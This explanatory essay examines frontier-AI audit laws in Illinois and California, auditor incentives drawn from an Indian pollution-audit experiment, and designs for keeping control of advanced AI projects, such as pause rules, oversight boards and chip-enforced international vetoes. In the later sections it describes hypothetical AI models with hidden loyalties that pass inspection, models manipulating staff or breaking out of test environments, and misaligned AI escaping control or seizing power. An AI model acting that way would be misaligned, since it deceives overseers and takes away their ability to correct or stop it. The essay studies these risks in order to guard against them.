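Illinois's SB 315, the Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act, passed the state's House 110 to 0 and its Senate 52 to 5, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). Governor JB Pritzker signed it in early July 2026. California and New York already required large developers to disclose how they manage risks. Illinois is the first state to also require an annual independent audit, according to Levi, Ridgway and colleagues' *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (2026). Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) describes this as a move from self-reported compliance to independent verification.

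The law applies to a company that had revenue above $500 million in the previous year and is developing a model that exceeds 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations, according to McDermott's *Illinois advances frontier AI transparency and audit requirements*. Each company must publish a framework that explains how it assesses and reduces catastrophic risks, and update it every year. From 1 January 2028 each company must also have an outside audit. MS Law Group's *Illinois Takes Aim at Frontier AI* lists three things the auditor must check: whether the company follows its framework, whether its internal controls work, and whether there are material gaps. The company publishes a summary of the audit, and regulators receive a redacted version.

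So the company writes the main standard the auditor judges it by. An auditor visiting Anthropic in March 2026 could not have faulted it for breaking its promise to pause, because Anthropic had deleted the promise in February. Such an audit is still useful against a company that ignores its own rules, but a company can make the audit easier to pass by promising less. If the phrase "material gaps" covers gaps in the framework itself, as well as failures to follow it, an auditor could object to a framework that promises too little.

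The penalties are small for companies of this size. Latham & Watkins' *Illinois Joins Growing State-Level Effort to Regulate Frontier AI* (2026) gives a maximum fine of $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Even the larger fine is only 0.6% of annual revenue for the smallest company the law covers. Latham & Watkins name the attorney general as the sole enforcer, whereas McDermott, writing before the governor signed, also listed the state's emergency management agency. Members of the public cannot sue under the Act, but it protects employees who report violations. That protection may help an auditor more than the fines do, because employees can point to problems that the company's records omit.

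### California regulates the auditors

California passed two related laws on 9 September 2026. One of them, SB 813 (text in GovBuddy's *SB 813*, 2026), lets the state's Government Operations Agency designate expert auditors as "independent verification organizations". The agency has until 1 January 2028 to set the criteria. No developer has to hire one of these organisations or undergo an audit.

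Under SB 813 a developer may pay its auditor at "reasonable market rates", but neither the payment nor its amount may depend on the result. The agency must also consider whether the auditor's operations and management are independent of the developer. These rules are sensible, but they don't stop a developer from replacing its auditor the year after it reports a serious fault. The agency must convene working groups to help write the standards, and the groups must include engineers from competing AI companies as well as safety experts. The engineers know the systems best, but their employers would benefit from lenient standards.

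The bill's treatment of liability changed before it passed. According to the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the March 2025 version would have given civil immunity for harms caused by an AI model that a designated private body had certified. That would have made a certificate very valuable to developers facing lawsuits and given them a strong reason to look for the most lenient certifier. In the final law, an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" a claim that an AI system caused harm. A developer can show the court a good audit, but the injured person can still argue that the auditor never tested what went wrong.

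The other law, AB 1405, sets up a public register of AI auditors. From 1 January 2029, nobody may sell or conduct a "covered AI audit" without registering, according to CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026). SB 813 uses the same term for an audit of the internal controls a company needs in order to comply with state law. A registered auditor may not take on a client if a financial, business or other relationship would reasonably be expected to impair its objectivity. Accenture would probably break that rule if it carried out such an audit of Anthropic, because the two companies have a joint business. The agency can remove an auditor who breaks the rules and refer the case to the attorney general.

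An earlier draft of AB 1405 banned auditors from taking a job with a client for 12 months after the audit. The final law bans them from seeking or accepting one only while they take part in the audit. An auditor could sign a favourable report and apply for a job at the company days later, unless the general rule on conflicts of interest applied.

| | White House accord | Illinois SB 315 | California SB 813 | California AB 1405 |
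|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who must be audited | Six companies, voluntarily | Large frontier developers | Nobody | Nobody |
| How often | Not stated | Yearly from 2028 | No set interval | No set interval |
| Standard | Whether controls work as intended | The developer's own framework and controls | Criteria the agency will set by 2028 | Controls needed to comply with state law |
| Independence | Required but undefined | An independent third party that the developer hires | No fee that depends on the result, no dependence on the developer | No conflicting interests, no job talks during the audit |
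| Penalty | None | Fines on the developer | The auditor can lose its designation | Removal from the register, referral to the attorney general |

Illinois will require audits and California will regulate auditors, but an Illinois audit could begin a year before California's register opens. At a hearing on an earlier version of AB 1405, Laura Bennett of the California Chamber of Commerce called the bill premature, saying that no objective standards exist for judging an AI auditor's work, according to Citizen Portal. The objection is serious, even though the Chamber represents businesses that might have to pay for audits, because a register can exclude people with obvious conflicts much more easily than it can identify competent auditors.

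### Gujarat: what happened when plants stopped choosing their auditors

Gujarat, an industrial state in western India, has long required many of its dirtier factories to have a yearly environmental audit. A private auditor measured the factory's air and water pollution and sent a report to the state's pollution regulator. Under the old system, the factory chose the auditor and paid the fee.

Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013), in *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, tested an alternative together with the regulator. They took 473 plants around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat and randomly placed about half of them under new rules for two years. The remaining plants kept the old system. The new rules made several changes at once:

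- Plants no longer chose their auditors, who were instead matched to them at random.
- A central fund paid every auditor the same fixed fee, which was high enough to cover a proper audit.
- Independent engineers revisited a random sample of plants soon after the audit and repeated the measurements.
- In the second year, auditors earned more if their readings agreed with the engineers'.

The old system was largely a sham. Auditors reported that only 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, the fine dust in chimney smoke. When the researchers had the same plants measured independently, 59% exceeded it. The auditors' readings also clustered suspiciously just below the limit.

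Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. Auditors who worked under both systems during the same period reported more truthfully only under the new one. This is strong evidence that the incentives caused the false reports, rather than a few dishonest people or poor equipment.

The plants' pollution also fell by 0.21 standard deviations, or about a fifth of the typical spread between plants, and the worst polluters made the biggest reductions. This makes sense because the regulator reserved its harshest penalties, such as closing a plant, for extreme violations, so an honest report put the worst polluters at real risk of those penalties.

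Random assignment of plants makes the overall result convincing. But because the researchers introduced most of the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each one achieved, or whether central payment would have worked without the rechecks.

### Applying the changes to AI audits

| Gap in the accord | Change in Gujarat | Possible version for AI |
|---|---|---|
| The company chooses the auditor | Random assignment | A public body draws the auditor from an approved list |
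| The company pays | A fixed fee from a central fund | Developers pay a levy into a fund that hires the auditors |
| Nobody checks the auditor's work | Engineers repeat some measurements | A second team repeats some of the tests |
| A bad finding has no set consequence | None, since the regulator could already punish plants | A law that delays the release until the company repairs the fault |

A rough calculation shows why the changes reinforce one another. Suppose an auditor makes a profit of $2 million a year from one developer and could keep the client for five more years. If there is a 50% chance that the developer drops an auditor who reports a serious fault, honesty costs the auditor $5 million on average. Rechecks deter a false report only if the penalty for getting caught is large enough:

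$$\text{penalty} > \frac{\text{cost of honesty}}{\text{share of audits rechecked} \times \text{chance that a recheck exposes a false report}}$$

If a second team rechecks one audit in five and always exposes a false report, the penalty has to exceed $25 million to deter false reports. Few audit firms would accept that risk. If a public body assigns and pays the auditors instead, the developer can no longer punish honesty by taking its business elsewhere. Honesty then costs the auditor roughly nothing, so even a small penalty is enough. The calculation leaves out conscience and reputation, which favour honesty, and the hope of a later job with the developer, which works against it.

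By this reasoning, California's ban on fees that depend on the result solves the smaller part of the problem. The larger part is that auditors still have a reason to please the company so that it hires them again. Anthropic has suggested that a government or a dedicated fund should eventually pay evaluators, which would be closer to the Gujarat model if the government or fund also chose them.

### Few auditors and no settled test

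Random assignment worked in Gujarat because there were hundreds of plants and many auditors who could do much the same job. Only six companies signed the accord. If four organisations were competent to audit them and two of those had business ties with a particular developer, only two would be left to draw from. Rotation would also waste what each auditor had learned. METR took 11 weeks to investigate the speed of Anthropic's research, and a new auditor would have to learn the same systems again. Companies would have to show their secrets to evaluators they had not chosen, who might work for a competitor the next year.

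Whoever draws up the approved list would have great power over the results. Eastland reports in *Trump backs independent AI audits in shift toward stronger safety measures* that Trump administration officials had been sceptical of the groups best suited to review AI models because many have ties to effective altruism. That movement tries to do the most good by calculating consequences, and its supporters often favour slower AI development. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, had dismissed outside assessments as "pseudoscience". A government with those views might leave METR off the list. An independent fund with its own board could avoid that, though someone would still have to appoint the board.

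The lack of a settled test is probably a worse obstacle. Two engineers who measure the dust in the same chimney on similar days should get similar numbers, so a large gap suggests that one of them is careless or lying. Evaluators of AI agents have no such agreed procedure. Sayash Kapoor, who studies how to evaluate agents, told the Associated Press that earlier methods looked only at an agent's final result, such as whether it had booked the right flight, and could miss serious mistakes along the way. Two honest evaluators could therefore disagree about whether an agent passes if one checks only the booking and the other reads the whole record.

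Rechecks deter false reports much less under these conditions. If uncertainty is so great that a recheck exposes only one false report in three, the penalty in the earlier example has to exceed $75 million instead of $25 million. A regulator would also be reluctant to impose any large penalty for what might be an honest disagreement.

Some questions in an AI audit have clear answers, though. An auditor can check whether the instructions running in a chatbot match the published ones, whether a filter was on during a given week, or whether two people approved a change before it took effect. A second auditor should get the same answer. The Gujarat rules would suit this kind of checking quite well and could be applied to it first, while researchers work on better tests of the models themselves. An audit limited to such questions could still miss a dangerous model if its records were in order.

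### What audit firms want

Audit executives have called for stricter rules since the accord. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, argues that without common standards, two developers could fulfil the same commitment with assessments of vastly different rigour. In one of Desai's examples, a developer hires a firm that helped design the controls under review, agrees a narrow scope and gets a favourable report. Customers then mistake the report for an endorsement of the whole system. Desai wants minimum qualifications, published methods, disclosure of commercial relationships, and independent review of the auditors' work.

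The article discloses that Desai runs Schellman, which sells accredited AI assessments. Stricter qualifications would bring it customers and could shut out small nonprofits that lack formal accreditation but understand dangerous capabilities better than most accountants do. The summary of Federal News Network's *I audit tech companies for a living* (2026) acknowledges a similar interest, arguing that a credible audit market protects both the public and careful auditors from rivals who undercut them.

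Their commercial interest doesn't make them wrong. The Gujarat experiment supports their warning about auditors competing to please clients, and its rechecks resemble the independent review Desai calls for. But Desai's proposals would still let developers choose and pay their assessors, the first thing the experiment changed. Audit firms have an obvious reason to prefer this, since random assignment would take away the clients they have won. Adopting their standards would not be enough to solve the problem of independence.

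### The government's own testers

A public testing body could avoid the problem of having to win the next contract. The United States has one in the Commerce Department, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), known until recently as the Center for AI Standards and Innovation. It doesn't compete with other firms for developers' business, so it could in principle recheck private audits as the engineers did in Gujarat. But events in 2026 raised doubts about its independence from the White House.

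In April the administration removed a former Anthropic researcher who had led the centre for only a few days. In June, officials including National Cyber Director Sean Cairncross told the centre to stop publishing its assessments of models while the government carried out a new executive order on AI testing, according to Hindustan Times' *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*. In October the news website The Information reported that three senior officials would move from the centre to the White House and report to Cairncross and Michael Kratsios, the director of the White House's science office, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official said the move was necessary because of coordination problems with the Commerce Department.

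According to the Associated Press' *Staff at the US center for AI safety*, two former officials told reporters in November of a looser arrangement, in which the centre's officials had been asked to report informally to a White House office. Critics fear that the administration could change or soften findings to suit the technology industry. Others think that being closer to the president could bring the centre more influence and money. It would benefit from both, since it has no permanent leader and a budget of $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's.

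The former officials spoke anonymously, and nobody has reported a case in which the White House altered a finding. Moving the centre's reporting line closer to the president makes interference easier, but the centre was never fully independent of the president. Even when it answered to the commerce department, the president could dismiss the commerce secretary, and the White House could remove the centre's director.

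The halt to publication probably does more damage, because outsiders can no longer compare the centre's assessments with a company's own claims or notice if the centre's judgements suddenly become more lenient. Some secrecy is reasonable, since a detailed account of how a model breaks into computers could help criminals do the same. But the centre could publish its overall conclusion, and say whether the developer had fixed the problem, without revealing the method.

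Outsiders also cannot see the rules the government uses. The June executive order set up a voluntary process, in which the centre has a role, for examining frontier models before release. In September a coalition of advocacy groups asked Trump to publish the framework behind that process (Americans for Responsible Innovation, *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework*, 2026). Unless the administration does so, readers could not tell what a model had to do to pass, even if the centre published its verdict.

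## Keeping one person from controlling an advanced AI project

In the United States, only the president can order the use of nuclear weapons, and no missile officer can launch one alone. This two-person rule protects well against a rogue officer but hardly at all against a reckless president. Researchers who worry about one person controlling an advanced AI project have proposed other arrangements that would let a board, any alarmed employee or several governments hold the project back.

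### What a missile crew checks

The US president's sole authority to order the use of nuclear weapons rests largely on policy tradition, according to the Federation of American Scientists' *All the King's Weapons*. The National Security Council first adopted it as written policy in 1948.

According to the Congressional Research Service, if warning systems detected an attack, the president would join an emergency conference with the defense secretary and senior commanders, who would assess the attack and explain the options. The president would choose a prepared war plan, or ask for another if time allowed, and then give identifying codes from a card that presidents always carry. The advisers may argue for a different choice, but neither they nor Congress can overrule the order.

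The two-person rule applies further down. For Minuteman missiles, which the Air Force keeps in underground silos, the steps are as follows:

1. A crew of two officers receives a launch order that contains an authorisation code.
2. The officers open a safe with two locks. Each of them can open only one lock.
3. They take out a sealed envelope and compare the code inside with the code in the order. Both must agree that the order is valid.
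4. Each officer puts a key into a separate slot, and they turn the keys together. The slots are too far apart for one person to reach both.
5. A second crew, in another control centre, also has to verify the code and turn its keys before the missiles launch.

On a submarine, the captain, executive officer and weapons officer must all confirm a launch order. Some of the keys are in a safe, and nobody on board knows the combination until it arrives with the order. Even the whole crew acting together would therefore struggle to launch without authorisation.

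The officers compare codes to confirm that the order is authentic. This check doesn't show why the president gave the order, whether an enemy has attacked, or whether the strike is wise.

In late 1973, while Richard Nixon was president, Harold Hering, an Air Force major training as a missile officer, asked how he could know that a launch order came from "a sane president". The Air Force pulled him from training and moved to discharge him for failing to show acceptable leadership. At his hearing, it argued that an officer who carries out a launch order does not need to know whether the order is lawful. Hering replied that he did need to know, because he was a human being. The board ruled against him, and he left the Air Force in 1975. A general said that Hering had attached conditions to obeying. Hering said that he had always been willing to follow orders and had assumed that somebody checked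 the president's decision.

The Air Force had a reasonable case for not letting crews judge the order, because two officers underground know very little about an international crisis. Dumbacher's *Who Can Start Nuclear War?* explains that deterrence depends on the belief that the military will retaliate as soon as the president gives a legal order, and that past reforms aimed to prevent unauthorised launches. But Hering was asking about the person who authorises a launch. A third officer with a third key would not have helped, because all three would have confirmed only that the order was genuine.

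The law provides a weak check. Officers must obey an order only if it is legal, but the Congressional Research Service expects doubts about legality to lead to consultation and a changed order more often than to a refusal.

### Why the president decides alone

The main argument for giving the president sole authority to launch nuclear weapons is speed. A missile from Russia could reach the United States in around 30 minutes, and one from a submarine near the American coast in about half that time. Some analysts estimate that the president would have less than 10 minutes to take in the information and decide. If a committee needed 20 minutes to assemble, American missiles might be destroyed before it could order a launch.

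Launching quickly also has dangers, because a warning of attack can be false, and the United States received several false warnings during the Cold War. Some analysts want to give up the option of launching within minutes, so that a president would have to wait for better information. Defenders of the option reply that a president can already choose to wait, and that an adviser today is unlikely to mistake an ambiguous signal for an all-out attack.

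The argument from speed does not apply to a first strike, because no incoming missile limits the time to decide. Dumbacher writes that reformers now focus on first strikes. One bill listed by the Congressional Research Service would require the defense secretary to inform Congress before obeying a nuclear order if Congress had not declared war. Judging by its title, the bill would not give Congress a veto.

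An AI project could easily copy the two-person rule and overlook its limits. Suppose two engineers must confirm any order to connect a new model to the internet, but they check only that the director signed it. They can stop a forger or a disgruntled colleague, but the director still decides alone, much as Musk could at xAI. To review the decision itself, the engineers would also need to see the test results, have the authority to refuse, and keep their jobs if they refused.

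### When a leader no longer needs people to cooperate

Even a leader with sole authority to launch nuclear weapons depends on other people to carry out the order, and people sometimes refuse. In 2023 OpenAI's employees reversed the dismissal of their chief executive by threatening to leave, because the company could not run without them. A leader with a sufficiently capable AI workforce might not face refusals or threats to leave.

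In *AI-enabled coups*, Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025) argue that advanced AI could let a very small group, or even one person, seize control of a state. A coup has always needed soldiers, officials and technicians, any of whom could refuse to take part or warn somebody. If AI systems can do this work and obey whoever controls them, the plotters no longer need those people's consent.

They describe three routes. A head of state could replace soldiers and civil servants with AI systems personally loyal to that leader. The head of an AI company could train models with secret loyalties. The models would pass inspection, the government or military would deploy them, and they would later act for the company's head. Or a few insiders could keep the most capable systems for themselves and use them to plan, persuade and break into computers better than anyone else.

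Hadshar explained this more fully in an interview with Qureshi in December 2025. Even a billionaire finds it hard to turn money into human labour, because people need the right skills, may dislike the work and are harder to coordinate in large numbers. But AI systems can be copied as long as the owner has enough computing power. Wealth would then buy power much faster than it does now, and most people's work, the one bargaining tool nobody can take from them, would no longer give them leverage.

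Hadshar accepts that the whole argument depends on AI becoming able to do most or all human work. She said that if AI had stopped improving at its late-2025 level, she would not have been very concerned about extreme concentration of power, though she would still have expected some companies to gain a lot of influence.

### Safeguards against a small group

Davidson and colleagues want AI developers to write and enforce rules against using their systems in this way, to audit models for secret loyalties, and to share advanced systems with several stakeholders. They want governments to supervise the leading projects more closely and to buy AI for critical systems from more than one supplier.

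Using several suppliers would also protect a reviewer quorum. If a ministry used ten AI reviewers built by one company, and the company's head had given them all the same secret loyalty, they would all approve that person's request.

In her interview, Hadshar put more weight on helping people notice what is happening. She suggested giving legislatures, courts and investigative journalists, not only the executive branch, access to the best AI systems. She also wanted companies and governments to disclose more about their systems' abilities and the deals they make. She favours these measures because they would help against a gradual loss of public control as well as a sudden coup.

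### Why wouldn't everyone else resist?

If a handful of people took control, almost everybody would lose, including many politicians, rich people and employees of rival AI companies. Together they would have far more resources than the plotters, so one might expect them to stop a coup well before it succeeded.

Hadshar takes this objection seriously and gives several reasons why resistance might fail. Courts and parliaments work at human speed and might react too late. People might not notice the danger because they can't see who controls the most computing power or what a company's best model can do. A war or mass unemployment might distract them. Some members of the elite might get rich enough from AI to stop objecting. Elections might continue while biased AI systems help party insiders choose the candidates and a few oligarchs make the important decisions.

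These are plausible ways for resistance to fail, but Hadshar doesn't measure how likely they are, and nobody could yet. Her points about speed and secrecy seem the strongest, since they would matter even if nearly everyone opposed the plotters. They also suggest that safeguards have to be in place before AI systems are capable enough to make a coup easy.

Qureshi also objected that earlier totalitarian regimes, such as Nazi Germany and the Soviet Union, eventually fell. These examples are less reassuring if the argument about cooperation is right, because rulers have often lost power when soldiers or officials stopped obeying them, and a ruler with loyal AI systems could not lose power that way. A foreign army could still defeat such a regime, unless the regime's AI also gave it a military advantage.

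Hadshar warns that safeguards against one kind of power grab could backfire by shifting the danger from one actor to another. For example, an audit might remove a military system's secret loyalty to a company head but leave a president with thousands of perfectly obedient robots. The audit would help only if someone also limited what the president could order the robots to do.

A commenter on *AI-enabled coups* added that a human coup might help a misaligned AI seize power for itself. The plotters would have to trust their AI systems with a great deal of power and could not easily use other people to control those systems. This risk should deter careful plotters, but those who believed their systems were loyal would probably ignore it.

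### A board for a centralised project

Some Americans want the government to build AGI (artificial general intelligence, AI that matches or exceeds people at all cognitive tasks) in a single national project, as it built the atomic bomb in the Manhattan Project. Hadshar is sceptical and worries more generally about putting all development in one institution. She and philosopher Will MacAskill prefer a model based on Intelsat, the international satellite organisation, in which an international body would give contracts to several competing developers.

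In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) asks how to reduce the risks of centralisation if it happens, without taking a position on whether it is wise. The most important check in the design is a civilian-led board of technical experts. An act of Congress would give the board binding power over decisions to train a large model with more computing power than before, and to use a finished model for specified research inside the project.

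The Manhattan Project had a weaker arrangement. Its Interim Committee advised the president and took advice from four physicists, who were not full members and could not make binding decisions. Scientists who disagreed about using the bomb on Japan had to send petitions.

Hastings-Woodhouse suggests a model closer to the Defense Nuclear Facilities Safety Board. The president appoints up to five members with Senate confirmation, and no more than three may come from one party. The energy department must respond to the board's recommendations but can reject them, so an AGI board would need stronger powers.

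A simple majority of the board would be enough for easily reversible decisions, such as approving a new testing method or changing what staff must report. Decisions that may be impossible to reverse, such as first using a new model internally or resuming training after a pause, would need a supermajority. The board would also vote by supermajority before training began, between its main stages, and whenever somebody wanted to give the model access to more data, computers or other systems. Each time, the technical team would have to present a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the next step is safe.

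The proposal does not fix the size of the supermajority. Requiring four votes out of five would work well with the limit on party membership, because a president could fill three seats with allies, who could then change a reporting rule but not restart a dangerous training run. This protection would disappear if the president could dismiss members at will or find a compliant expert from the other party.

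Finding suitable experts may be hard. Hastings-Woodhouse cites a survey in which most of the 111 AI experts had not heard of basic concepts in catastrophic risk. The board would judge only technical safety and leave diplomacy and military strategy to others, which would keep it from becoming too powerful itself. Fear of a foreign rival could still influence how much risk its members accept.

### Who may stop and who may restart

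Under Hastings-Woodhouse's pause rule, any member of staff could halt a training run immediately, however junior. Suppose a technician sees a model trying to break out of its test environment:

1. The technician tells a designated contact, the only other person needed to carry out the halt.
2. Within the hour, the technician or a colleague sends a written justification to the compliance and risk-monitoring teams.
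3. If they find the threat credible, the case goes to the board and a senior official in the executive branch within several more hours.
4. The board decides whether to extend the pause or resume training.

Senior staff would take turns as the contact and would not interact with the model while on duty, in case it had learned to manipulate people. The president could also order a halt, but only through the same contact, because the data centre would have no outside network connection. The president could make that decision alone, but starting again would need the board's approval. This is almost the reverse of nuclear launch, where the president alone can start the irreversible action.

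Restarting the run needs more people than stopping it because a mistaken restart can do more harm. If any one of 500 employees can stop the run, the most worried of them decides, which is tolerable for a short pause because a mistake wastes only a little time. If any one of them could also restart it, that decision would fall to the least worried, and a mistake might be permanent. Requiring several approvals prevents one ambitious or careless person from restarting it alone.

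A single employee also needs the power to order a stop, because sometimes only one person has seen the problem. If a stop required two votes, that person would first have to persuade a colleague who had not looked at the evidence. At Toyota, any production-line worker who suspects a fault can similarly pull a cord that stops the line.

The argument from speed is weaker for AI than for nuclear weapons. In a missile attack, a president who waits may lose the ability to retaliate, but a project that pauses training can usually resume later. Pausing becomes risky if a rival is about to overtake the project, which gives managers a reason to exaggerate the rival's progress. Several Manhattan Project scientists later thought that wrong estimates of German and Soviet progress had made their own work less cautious. Hastings-Woodhouse would therefore separate the people who assess foreign projects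 from those who build the AI.

### What false alarms cost

Suppose 500 employees can stop a run planned to last 100 days, and each raises a false alarm once every ten years on average. They would raise about 14 during the run. The project would lose about 14 hours if each pause lasted an hour, but about 41 days if each lasted three days. False alarms are tolerable only if somebody can dismiss them quickly, which is why longer pauses need more senior approval.

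After a dozen alarms that turn out to be harmless, reviewers may stop looking carefully, as users of Claude Code did with permission prompts. A manager may also start to punish staff who cause delays. Hastings-Woodhouse wants legal protection for whistleblowers and a separate channel for disagreements, in which a representative could argue an employee's case anonymously.

Somebody could also stop the run to sabotage it. Hastings-Woodhouse considers a milder rule under which staff could only request a pause and another team would have to respond quickly. But nobody can yet rule out an AI system improving itself and escaping control within hours or even minutes, so the proposal favours an immediate halt. Requiring senior approval for the halt to continue after the first hour limits the damage. The project could reduce it further by requiring approval from the start for a second halt for the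 same reason.

The contact is a weak point because a halt fails if that person is asleep or under pressure to ignore it. An easy improvement would be to appoint two contacts, either of whom could stop the run.

The rules also conflict if the board is divided. Longer pauses need more senior approval, which suggests a pause ends when nobody extends it. But resuming needs a supermajority, which suggests the pause continues until enough members vote to end it. If three of five members want to resume and the rule requires four, the run would restart under the first reading and stay stopped under the second. The second reading should apply once a case reaches the board, since otherwise a bare majority could restart the run by refusing to extend the pause.

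A pause might last a long time. Hastings-Woodhouse thinks nobody may be able to write a convincing safety case for a very advanced model before training it, and accepts that the rules could delay AGI. A government that started the project to beat China would find a long delay hard to tolerate, and Congress could change the law that gives the board its power.

### When several states must sign

Even a strong American board would give other countries little say over an American project. Aarne and Petrie (2025), in *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees*, propose putting some of the control in the AI chips. Each chip would contain a protected processor that checks what the chip is doing. For example, the processor could block the training of a model above a certain size unless the model had passed safety tests.

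The chips would accept a software update that changes these rules only if every approver had digitally signed it. The approvers would probably be a few major powers or blocs, and smaller states might share one signature.

Every approver has a veto, which protects the system against abuse. No government could rewrite the rules to favour itself, and a group of governments could not slow down the chips that one rival depends on. An approver that wanted to escape the rules would have to break the chips' protection or start making chips without it. Making new chips would take time, so the others could respond.

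Requiring unanimity makes negotiations take longer as the number of signatories grows, which is a serious problem when AI changes within months. It also makes the system's tolerance for risk depend mostly on the most risk-tolerant approver. If an accident persuades four of five states to ban a dangerous kind of training, but the fifth thinks the risk is small, the ban applies nowhere. The most cautious state can likewise block any attempt to relax a rule. Much therefore depends on whether the first rules are strict or permissive.

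A state could also use its veto for blackmail. Each update would expire after perhaps three months so that nobody could keep running old rules, and the chips would lock if the approvers failed to agree on the next one. A state that had secretly found a way around the controls on its own chips could then disable everyone else's by refusing to sign. Aarne and Petrie would let a majority extend the existing rules, but changing them would still require every signature.

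Here too, different decisions need different thresholds, but the lower threshold creates problems. With only three approvers, two can refuse an extension and make demands of the third. A majority might also sign a strict new update in public while secretly extending the old rules for a hidden data centre. Aarne and Petrie suggest technical ways to prevent two conflicting signatures, but leave the details to further research.

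They also discuss a k-of-n rule and an agreement without enforcement by the chips:

| Arrangement | Main advantage | Main drawback |
|---|---|---|
| Every approver signs each change | No state has to accept a rule aimed at it | One state can block an urgent restriction |
| Four of five sign each change | One state cannot block the others | Four states can make a rule that harms the fifth |
| States prove that they follow agreed norms, but chips do not enforce them | Nobody gains new power to restrict another state's chips | A state can leave the agreement suddenly |

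Major powers would probably reject the four-of-five rule unless they had a veto in practice. Aarne and Petrie think the agreement without enforcement may be the most stable of these arrangements, because if one state breaks it, the others can stop complying at once. States whose chips enforce the agreement might need time to remove the restrictions, and the violator could build up a lead in the meantime.

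### Which designs exist

Only the nuclear launch system is in operation. Hastings-Woodhouse's AGI board and Aarne and Petrie's system of national signatures are only proposals, and the safeguards that Davidson and colleagues list are recommendations.

Some parts of this kind of oversight have working counterparts. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission lets employees take a technical disagreement to a three-person panel, ideally from outside their chain of command. Several teams at OpenAI can pause research without a vote. Chip makers already sell products with security modules, but Aarne and Petrie expect many of these to be too weak for governments that distrust one another. They think the physical protection around the processor in particular may need a new design, developed jointly so that each country can look for hidden flaws.
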